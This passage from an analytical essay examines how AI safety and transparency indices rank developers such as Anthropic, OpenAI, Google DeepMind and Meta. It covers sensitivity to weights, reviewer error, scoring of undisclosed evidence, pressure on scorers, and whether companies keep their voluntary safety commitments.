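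A company can therefore move up or down the ranking because of changes in other companies' scores rather than its own. Meta's score rose by 0.22 points between December and July, but it would have climbed to fourth without any rise, because xAI and Z.ai both dropped below its December score. Alibaba rose from eighth to sixth despite losing 0.11 points. Letter grades can also be a poor guide to how much a score changed. The scorecard marks OpenAI and DeepSeek with the same downward arrow, although OpenAI lost 0.03 points and DeepSeek lost 0.55.

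The institute also added two indicators between the editions, one on safety incidents and one on military use, both in the current harms domain. These additions explain little of the change in rankings. Four of the ten pairs of companies among the lower five still switch order if one leaves that domain out and averages the December letter grades for the other five domains, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). xAI had an F for current harms in both editions, so most of its fall came from other domains.

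A change in the panel's standards is more plausible. Two of the eight December reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. In December, Z.ai had a D+ for risk assessment, and Alibaba and DeepSeek each had a D. In July all three had an F, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that the companies at the bottom offered little or nothing to assess. It is more likely that the panel gave less credit when it had little evidence than that all three companies cut back their testing within a few months. DeepSeek's scores also suggest a change in standards. They nearly tripled in five months and then lost most of the gain in the next seven, and few companies' safety practices change that much so quickly.

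xAI answered the institute's survey for the December edition but not for July, and Meta did the opposite. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from a C to a D, while Meta's rose from a D− to a D+. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total score, so these changes account for about 0.17 points of xAI's 0.52-point fall and 0.10 points of Meta's 0.22-point rise. Part of the most prominent change in the ranking may therefore come from which company answered the survey.

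Even the top three have changed order. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind between the first edition, in December 2024, and the second. It did so partly by publishing its whistleblowing policy and sharing information with the institute.

SaferAI's ratings changed most when it changed its method. Google DeepMind ranked second in October 2024, when SaferAI considered everything a developer had published. By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only safety frameworks, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes, and Google DeepMind ranked fourth. At that point, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI scored 35, 33, 22, 20 and 18 per cent. In the latest ratings they score 34, 33, 21, 20 and 16 per cent, in the same order.

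Small differences in score remain even when the document under review stays the same. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of SaferAI's paper, gave Anthropic 35 per cent. The later version gives it 34, although Anthropic's May 2025 policy was already in force when SaferAI did the earlier scoring. The one-point drop halved Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

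### Other weights

Anthropic and OpenAI score almost the same in the ratings by Stelling and colleagues when the four dimensions are weighted equally, but they are strong in different areas.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | −6 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | −7 |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | +3 |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | +14 |

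Anthropic's lead depends on governance. Let g be the weight of governance, and let the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Their differences average (−6 − 7 + 3) / 3 = −3.33, so Anthropic's lead in percentage points is

14g − 3.33(1 − g) = 17.33g − 3.33.

With g at 25 per cent, the lead is 1 point. The lead disappears when g = 3.33 / 17.33, or about 19 per cent, and below that OpenAI comes first. OpenAI would also come first if risk analysis counted for more than 34 per cent, or risk identification for more than 36 per cent, with the other weights kept equal.

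These weights are all defensible. A regulator might give identification 40 per cent because a company cannot control a risk it has failed to identify. Someone who mainly wants to know who can stop a release would give governance more than a quarter. If every way of dividing the weight among the four dimensions is equally likely, Anthropic leads in about 57 per cent of them. The figures are rounded to whole percentages, so even with equal weights the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to almost 2 points.

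Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. If one developer scores at least as high as another on every dimension, no set of weights can rank it lower. This is true of 33 of the 66 pairs among SaferAI's 12 developers. In the other 33, each developer scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, both score 18 per cent overall, but Amazon scores higher on identification and analysis and Microsoft scores higher on treatment and governance, so their order depends on the weights.

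Anthropic and OpenAI are much harder to move from the top two places. In 18 of their 20 pairings with the other ten developers, they match or beat the other company on every dimension. Only unusual weights would reverse the order in the remaining two. If the other three dimensions split the remaining weight equally, Meta would pass Anthropic only if risk analysis counted for more than 76 per cent of the total, and G42 would pass OpenAI only if governance counted for more than 81 per cent. With an uneven split, Meta could pass Anthropic with less weight on risk analysis, but treatment and governance together would still have to count for less than about 22 per cent.

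The top of the AI Safety Index is even less sensitive to domain weights. In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a better letter grade than every other developer in all six domains, so no choice of weights could lift Meta or anyone below it into the top three. Anthropic's first place is also fairly secure, because Anthropic had a better letter grade than OpenAI in four domains and the same grade in the other two. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI is slightly ahead in one of those two, risk assessment, so OpenAI could come first only if that domain outweighed nearly everything else.

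Weights matter again lower in the ranking. Z.ai has a C− for current harms and Meta a D−, but Meta does better in four other domains. Based on the letter grades, Z.ai would overtake Meta if current harms counted for more than about 44 per cent of the overall grade instead of 17. A weight like that might well suit someone choosing a chatbot for a school, but it would not suit someone worried about the theft of a dangerous model.

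### Reviewers and rounding

A ranking also depends on who grades the developers. Because neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI publishes each rater's scores, outsiders cannot calculate how closely the raters agreed.

Reliability can be expressed as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the companies. If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

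k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which also gave the reliability of the nuclear plants' survey averages. Suppose that the real differences between companies have a standard deviation of 0.8 grade points, which is about the spread of the July 2026 scores. Suppose also that a single reviewer's score for a company has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4, after allowing for how strict that reviewer is in general. Then

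r = 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.80.

The table shows how the results change as the panel grows. If two companies were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in the last column would arise by chance only 5 per cent of the time. That gap equals 1.96 × √(2 × 0.4² / k), where k is the panel size.

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
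| 7 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The ranking's reliability is as high as 0.97 mainly because the best and worst companies are far apart, so it offers much less reassurance about the order of neighbouring companies. In July 2026, only two of the eight gaps between neighbours exceeded 0.42 points: 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta, and 0.44 between Meta and Z.ai. Z.ai led Alibaba by 0.01, and at the current level of error the institute would need more than 12,000 reviewers to tell whether that gap was real.

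If the December panel of eight reviewers and the July panel of seven had shared no members, a company's score would have had to change by about 0.41 points to stand out from reviewer error by the same standard. The falls for xAI and DeepSeek were larger than this, but Meta's rise and Z.ai's fall were not. Six reviewers served on both panels, which should reduce the error in these changes somewhat, because a reviewer with an unusual opinion of a company probably held it both times.

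The real errors may be larger or smaller than 0.4. Some reviewers did not grade every domain, so some averages come from fewer than seven people. The reviewers also used the same evidence sheets. If the institute's staff missed a company's policy, the whole panel could mark that company down, and a larger panel would not correct the mistake.

One reviewer could have changed the lower half of the December ranking. If all eight reviewers had graded every domain, and one had given Alibaba a C+ instead of a D− in each, Alibaba's score would have risen by 1.6 / 8 = 0.20 points, enough to move it from last place to fourth.

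Rounding can reorder the same developers. Averaging the published letter grades puts Alibaba ahead of Z.ai in July 2026. In December, it moves Z.ai from fifth place to fourth, with 0.95, and leaves xAI and Meta tied at 0.88. Readers should treat two companies as level if rounding can reverse their order.

The institute could measure much of this directly by asking reviewers to regrade a few of the previous edition's evidence sheets, mixed in with the new ones and with the old grades removed. If the scores for unchanged evidence fell, the panel would have become stricter, and the institute could allow for that before announcing that a company had deteriorated. Regrading would take each reviewer some time, but the index tracks companies from edition to edition, and at present its scores do not separate changes in a company from changes in the reviewers.

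### Other indices

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both score Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Institute's ranking of these five differs from SaferAI's only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which gives a tau of 0.8. The December edition, which is closer in date to SaferAI's evidence, also differs on the order of xAI and Meta, which lowers tau to 0.6. A tau of 0.6 is weak support for either ranking, since 14 of the 120 possible orders of five companies would agree with SaferAI's at least that well. The two organisations also share some criteria, which should make them agree more than independent raters would.

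Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch scores developers on their safety practices in general, and their safety frameworks are only one component. Stelling and colleagues report its overall scores for Google DeepMind and Meta, which differ sharply from their own scores.

| Index | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 2.08 | 1.10 |
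| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between their ratings. It sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, which made it possible to divide the disagreement into three parts. Disagreement about how a company performs in the same category (measurement) accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence, for example because one agency judges working conditions by staff turnover and another by court cases. Disagreement about what to include (scope), as when one agency counts lobbying and another ignores it, accounted for 38 per cent. Disagreement about how much each category should count (weight) accounted for 6 per cent.

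Stelling and colleagues explain the reversal of Meta and Google DeepMind mainly by the indices' different scopes. SaferAI assesses only frameworks, while the other indices also cover safety research and companies' published reports about their models. Google DeepMind does a good deal of safety research, and SaferAI gives no credit for it.

The AI Safety Index allows a rough test of whether scope explains the disagreement, because it has a separate domain for safety frameworks, with four indicators that match SaferAI's four dimensions. If scope were the whole explanation, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta should disappear in that domain. In December 2025, Google DeepMind had a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+, a gap of 1.0 points, compared with 0.98 in the overall scores. By July 2026, both companies had updated their frameworks, and the gap had narrowed to 0.3 in that domain (a C against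 a C−) and 0.69 overall. Scope may therefore explain part of the disagreement in July, but it explains almost none of it in December.

Most of the December gap probably comes from how SaferAI scores the documents. SaferAI marks down loose wording, and it found that Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta describes in more detail how its models could cause a catastrophe and how it would monitor them after release. A reviewer less concerned with wording could prefer Google DeepMind's document to Meta's.

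Reviewers may also have let their general opinion of a company affect their grade for its framework. Berg and colleagues found this "rater effect" among ESG agencies, whose overall view of a firm influenced their scores in particular categories. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index who has just read about Google DeepMind's research may grade its framework more generously. In that case scope still matters, but indirectly, because evidence from outside the framework affects how the reviewer reads it.

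Changing the weights could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta in SaferAI's ratings, but could hardly produce a gap as large as the one in December. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta only on risk treatment, by 27 per cent to 20. It would lead overall if risk treatment made up more than about 32 per cent of the total score and the other three dimensions were weighted equally. If risk treatment were the only dimension, its lead would be 7 percentage points. Weights may have mattered more in July, when reviewers for the AI Safety Index praised Meta's threat modelling and Google DeepMind's security levels. SaferAI also scores Meta higher on risk modelling and Google DeepMind higher on risk treatment, which includes security. If both sets of raters see the same strengths, they may disagree about the total because they value those strengths differently.

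Weights can change the order of companies with close scores, even though they explained only a small share of the disagreement in the ESG study. Berg and colleagues measured disagreement across hundreds of companies, most of them far enough apart that modest changes in weight would make little difference. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart, as are Meta and Google DeepMind, and a moderate change of weights is enough to reverse the order of either pair.

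### Tiers and exact ranks

Broad tiers are much more stable than exact ranks, but they depend on the index. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have scored clearly above the other developers in three successive editions, and no reweighting of the July 2026 domains could change that. In SaferAI's ratings, only Anthropic and OpenAI are in the leading group, at least 9 points ahead of everyone else. Google DeepMind, at 20 per cent, is much closer to xAI than to OpenAI. Google DeepMind therefore belongs in the leading group for safety practice in general, but not for the commitments in its framework.

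The evidence for ranking Anthropic above OpenAI is moderately good in the AI Safety Index and poor in SaferAI's ratings. Anthropic led the AI Safety Index by 0.54, 0.36 and 0.38 points in its three editions. Either of the last two gaps could be reviewer error on its own. The same error is less likely to recur in every edition, although several reviewers served more than once and may have kept the same preferences. In SaferAI's ratings, a reader who gives governance slightly less weight than SaferAI does has good reason to rank OpenAI first.

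Among the lower-ranked developers, the data support only a few distinctions. Meta was probably ahead of the rest in July 2026, since its lead over Z.ai was fairly large, but seven months earlier it had been indistinguishable from the companies ranked near it. The order of Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI should not influence a decision. A recruit or regulator would do better to compare those companies on the domain most relevant to the decision, where the differences can be much larger. Z.ai and xAI, for instance, are 0.23 points apart overall, but Z.ai has a C− for current harms and xAI has an F.

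## What disclosure and silence show

The developers near the bottom of the AI Safety Index publish little about safety, so their grades depend on how reviewers interpret silence. One developer that reports no tests for dangerous capabilities may never have run any, while another may have run them and kept the results private. An index that gives both the same score has disclosure bias, the error that arises when a score depends on what a developer chooses to publish.

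### The argument from silence

The case for marking down silent developers has three premises:

- Careful developers have more good practice to show than careless ones.
- Publishing it costs them little.
- Outsiders think less of a developer that publishes nothing.

If all three are true, careful developers will publish, and silence suggests that a developer has little to show. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of this argument in 1981, for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

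Suppose the quality of developers' safety practices is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders rate every silent developer at the average of the silent group. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The rest then have an average of 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst stay silent.

The result changes if publishing has a cost of c points. A developer of quality q then publishes only if q − c is higher than the average of the silent group. If everyone below a cut-off q* stays silent, their average is q*/2, so the cut-off is where

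q* − c = q*/2, which gives q* = 2c.

If publishing harms a developer by 5 points, only developers below 10 stay silent, so silence is a bad sign. If the harm is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent, including some fairly good developers. At 50 or more, nobody publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from silence. An index compiler should therefore ask how much publishing each fact would harm the developer.

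### What publishing costs

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 developers disclose each of 100 facts about their leading models and how they build and release them. Google told the researchers that it would not publish how much computing power it used for training, because competitors could combine that figure with other details to work out its methods. Trade secrecy is a plausible reason, since the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, publish their figures. However, IBM said its model cost about $10 million and Writer said $7–8 million, so competitors may have less to learn from them than from Google.

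For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's only explanation was that the information is proprietary. That reason is too general for outsiders to check.

Disclosure can also expose developers to lawsuits. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, so developers have an obvious motive not to list their training data, and only IBM names the sources it licenses. Liability may also explain why 12 of the 13 developers publish tests of what their models can do, while only four test for risks before release and publish the results when the model comes out. All 13 publish their terms of use, which help them in court. Silence for legal reasons can still be informative, because the company with most to fear from a lawsuit may be the one that behaved worst. But a developer that hides where it got its books may still be careful about dangerous capabilities.

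Security is a weaker excuse, at least for withholding general descriptions. Eight of the 13 developers describe how they prevent theft of their models in enough detail to earn the point. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. A developer that says nothing about theft therefore deserves more suspicion than one that withholds its computing figures.

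Publishing also takes staff time. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to write a report. Another said that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

Whether outsiders will think less of a silent developer depends on who its customers are. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. Most chatbot users have little use for such details, so a company with millions of them loses few by saying nothing, whether or not it is careful. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points out of 100, while the other nine average 29.

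Careful developers do not always have more to show. A company that tests its models thoroughly will find more faults than one that barely tests them, so its honest report may look worse.

### Chinese developers

Countries also differ in what they expect companies to publish. American developers often make voluntary public commitments, while Chinese developers are mainly subject to government rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese regulations require AI companies to register their algorithms, assess security before release, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. Much of the required information goes to officials, so a Chinese developer could have extensive safety documents that foreign reviewers don't see.

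The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and explains how much force each type has. National laws are binding. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. Draft rules carry no penalties, though companies often start following them early. The institute says it does not know whether a company is more likely to keep its own promise or to follow a draft rule, and leaves reviewers to decide. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works at Renmin University in Beijing and runs an AI safety institute there.

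The extra context did not lead to high grades. In July 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for both risk assessment and existential safety. The institute wrote that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies, and criticised the companies for leaving long-term safety to the government.

That criticism is reasonable if the index is meant to measure a company's own initiative. But the institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. A reviewer who discounts what Chinese law requires should discount some of that work too. The index could treat Chinese and American companies consistently by recording what each developer does and, separately, whether the law requires it.

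Language is another obstacle. When Wan and colleagues scored Alibaba and DeepSeek, a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching, but they warn that they may still have missed material that is hard to find in English. They also suspect that some indicators assume Western arrangements, such as in how a company works with its government. The two companies got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, possibly because they follow the same norms or because the team missed the same kinds of documents for both.

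The absence of reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which divided reviewers for the AI Safety Index, is a harder version of this problem. How much it should count in the companies' favour depends on whether a case would have become public. Suppose that half of all companies punish staff who complain. If 60 per cent of those companies would have been exposed by now, the chance that a company with a clean record is one of them is

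(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29 per cent.

If only 5 per cent would have been exposed, the chance is 49 per cent, almost the same as before anyone looked. A clean record is therefore slightly stronger evidence at Mistral, where European law protects whistleblowers, than at the two Chinese companies. In practice, it did very little for their grades. All three companies got an F for governance, while Alibaba, which has a documented retaliation case, got a D−.

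### How to score missing evidence

Someone compiling an index can count missing evidence as zero, leave it out, or give a range of scores from the worst case to the best. The Future of Life Institute counts it as zero on its whistleblowing scale, and Mushkani calculates all three. The choice can change which company ranks first, as in this invented comparison of two developers on ten equally weighted practices.

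| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it follows the practice | 6 | 4 |
| Evidence that it does not | 4 | 1 |
| No evidence | 0 | 5 |
| Score if missing evidence counts as zero | 60% | 40% |
| Score if the compiler leaves it out | 60% | 80% |
| Range from worst to best case | 60% | 40–90% |

Each method makes an assumption about the five practices on which B is silent. If B actually follows a share p of them, its true score is

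(4 + 5p) / 10,

which is higher than A's if p is more than 0.4. Counting silence as zero assumes that p is 0. Leaving it out assumes that p is 0.8, the same as B's published record, which is probably too generous because companies tend to publish their successes. A regulator with access to B could estimate p by checking two or three of the five practices at random.

The methods also give developers different incentives. If the compiler leaves out missing evidence, A can raise its score from 60 to 100 per cent by withdrawing everything it has published about its four failures. Counting silence as zero removes that incentive, but it gives a company no reason to admit a failure, since silence earns the same score. A range avoids both problems but often doesn't produce a ranking. For an index of safety practice, the best compromise is to publish the range and count silence as zero only where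 publishing would place little burden on the developer.

Scoring missing information as zero also penalises developers when an index's compilers overlook something they have published. Wan and colleagues searched for evidence on six companies themselves and had an AI agent search separately. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. A single unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a company has published nothing on an indicator.

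### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Counting silence as zero is correct in a transparency index, because the index measures disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a developer one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough information, with no partial credit. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

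In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power, energy and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it monitors misuse.

Two researchers score each indicator separately for every developer and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they made 1,300 pairs of judgements and agreed on 89.4 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Developers met about 31 per cent of the indicators at that stage, so two people who handed out points at random at the same rate would agree about 57 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

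(0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.75,

which is fairly good.

The developers' part in the process has changed. In 2023 the researchers collected public information, scored ten developers and let them contest the results. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include previously unpublished information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies they contacted (30 per cent) agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote reports for six others so that the index could still include companies such as Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

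All 13 developers could then respond to their initial scores. Their corrections and additions raised the average by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

The table shows the results for the developers in the 2025 edition. The averages in the last row include developers that appeared only in earlier editions.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
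| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all developers | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The eight developers in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average. Much of this gain came from the new process, in which companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in their 2024 reports. Some of this information was only a statement that an indicator did not apply. For example, several companies earned points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data.

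The index's average score fell from 58 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The nine developers in both editions fell by only 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

Even the 6-point drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, altered 36 and kept only nine. They deliberately made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports.

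Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much training data it used, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Among the six developers in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and now have the two lowest.

### Transparency and safety culture

A high score on this index is weak evidence of a good safety culture, mainly because few of the indicators relate to it. Only three cover internal accountability, so a company could miss all three and still score 97. They record whether a company discloses a whistleblower policy, a body that reviews models before release, and its commitments to governments.

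IBM scores 49 points higher than Anthropic, for example, but 31 of those points come from the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, where IBM has all 34 points and Anthropic has three. On safeguards built into the model, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI each score four out of five. Publishing how much water a training run used helps people studying the environment, but it doesn't show whether managers would delay a dangerous model.

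The transparency index and the AI Safety Index rank companies similarly. For the eight developers they share, Kendall's tau between the 2025 transparency scores and the July 2026 safety scores is 0.64, the same as between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index. Careful companies may also be open, but reviewers for the AI Safety Index work mostly from published evidence, so a secretive company would do badly on both indices even if its private conduct were excellent. The comparison also omits the three most transparent developers, because the AI Safety Index does not cover them.

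Transparency scores also depend on effort. Companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, while those that left the job to the researchers average 25. To test whether the first group was simply more open, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that require something public, such as a change log or downloadable model weights, so a private report makes no difference. The first group averaged 4.6 points out of six and the second 3.5. The first group therefore seems somewhat more open, but its lead on these indicators is far smaller than the two-to-one gap in total scores.

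Outsiders can still learn something about a company's integrity if it publishes facts that make it look bad. An index compiler could count how often a developer reports a failed test or a missed deadline before anyone else reveals it. That count would be better evidence of a good safety culture than the total number of disclosures.

### How scoring changes behaviour

Rishi Bommasani, the lead researcher on the first transparency index, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

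The index appears to have changed how some companies behave. Some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made security promises to the American government found that, by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they kept them. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 developers disclosed their protections against theft in 2025, partly because the index had led some to publish them. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so these figures do not measure a trend exactly.

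New disclosures make a company more transparent but may not make it safer, because a company that describes its security measures for the first time may not have improved them. Filling in a report could lead to changes in practice, for instance if staff ask another team for test results and learn that nobody ran the test. But disclosures alone cannot show how often this happens. The compiler of an index could find out by asking companies when they adopted each practice as well as whether they have it.

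Companies also learn to tailor their disclosures to the scorers. In 2025 the researchers included an example answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the format of these examples. This makes the answers easier to compare, and IBM did disclose substantial facts, including a breakdown of its costs. But a well-formatted answer can hide a gap. For example, the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0, although the model assessed was Granite 3.3.

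Making the indicators stricter helps prevent this, because companies can't keep reusing answers that satisfied the old wording, but it also makes scores from different years harder to compare. One solution is to keep a fixed group of indicators for measuring change and replace the rest regularly. The nine indicators that remain from 2023 are too few for this.

A ranking may also have little effect on companies in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid coming last but gain little from coming first. If so, a published minimum standard might influence them more than a ranking does.

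### Pressure on the scorers

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows how organisations can respond when a ranking matters to them. The bank first published the report in 2003 and, from the 2006 edition, ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business. The ranking eventually covered 190 countries. Governments announced targets for their rank, and many made real reforms, such as cutting the number of steps needed to register a company.

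They could also target what the bank measured. The bank assessed most countries by the rules for a standard type of company in the largest business city, and very populous countries by the rules in the two largest. India, whose government had set a goal of reaching the top 50, rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in 2020. The bank collected its evidence on India in Mumbai and Delhi, so businesses elsewhere may have seen much less improvement than the ranking implied.

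The scandal that ended the report involved the bank's own staff. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that a draft of the 2018 edition had ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before, at a time when the bank's leaders were seeking China's support for a capital increase. According to the investigators, aides to the president, Jim Yong Kim, and the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressured the team, which changed some of China's data and ranked the country 78th in the published edition. Georgieva denied acting improperly, and the board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had. The bank discontinued the report as soon as the findings came out.

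The bank also sold governments advice on how to improve their results, much as SaferAI advised a developer whose framework it rates. *Doing Business* had published methods and a large professional staff, but neither prevented the changes to China's data, since publishing a formula does little to stop someone from altering the figures that go into it.

The groups that score AI developers are less exposed in one respect, since they do not need the developers to fund them. But many of the people who do the scoring could later work for those companies. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the 2025 transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this, stated that all the scores were final before he started there, and had Bommasani review his work.

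Compilers also need companies to cooperate. A developer that dislikes its score can refuse to answer the next survey, which leaves a gap in the evidence and may tempt the compiler to be lenient. Companies can also press for higher scores in private discussions of drafts, though most of the resulting changes may be legitimate corrections. Compilers could protect themselves by publishing every first score beside the final one, with the company's argument and the reason for any change. Readers could then see whether a company had supplied new evidence or merely complained.

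## Whether scores predict what developers do

Forecasters want to know whether an AI developer will publish the tests it promised, hold back a dangerous model or lose control of one of its systems. A safety score helps them only if companies with high scores later behave differently from companies with low ones. Staff surveys have some record of predicting accidents in other industries, but the AI indices are only a few years old. The best evidence so far concerns promises, because anyone can check whether a company kept them.

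### Promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included searching their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024.

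The study's 30 yes-or-no indicators quote the commitments word for word. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6 per cent. They would have agreed on about 50 per cent by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.51, well below the 0.75 for the latest transparency index. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, "protecting children" could mean blocking the creation of abusive images or monitoring how young children use chatbots.

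OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent. Anthropic had 80 per cent, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The average was 53.3 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.3.

A missing point does not mean a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and the researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Some of the 11 companies that earned nothing for protecting model weights may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. Only 17 fits the individual scores it describes.)

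A company can also earn a point without doing anything difficult. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Companies also kept their points when their other actions worked against the same goal. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

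Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. Without that information, a forecaster can't tell promises that altered a company's conduct from promises to carry on as before. A company that keeps promises to carry on as before may still break one that would delay a profitable launch.

Four of the study's 16 companies also appear in the AI Safety Index. The two rankings of these four differ only in the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Chance would produce agreement at least that close one time in six. The study covers 2023 and 2024, before most editions of the index, and both rankings draw on what companies publish. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence about whether the index predicts what developers do.

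### Broken, revised and kept promises

Promises with a date or a document attached are the easiest to check. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, xAI missed its own deadline for a safety report in May 2025. In July it released Grok 4 without the promised model card, which describes how a developer tested a model and where the model could cause problems. A late model card is better than none, but people who start using the model on the first day have to decide without it. Tom's Guide also notes that safety reports from several developers had been missing at launch and that some took months to appear, so a forecaster should compare xAI with that record rather than with perfect punctuality.

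Promises to pause are harder to judge, because the conditions that trigger them may never clearly be met. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds.

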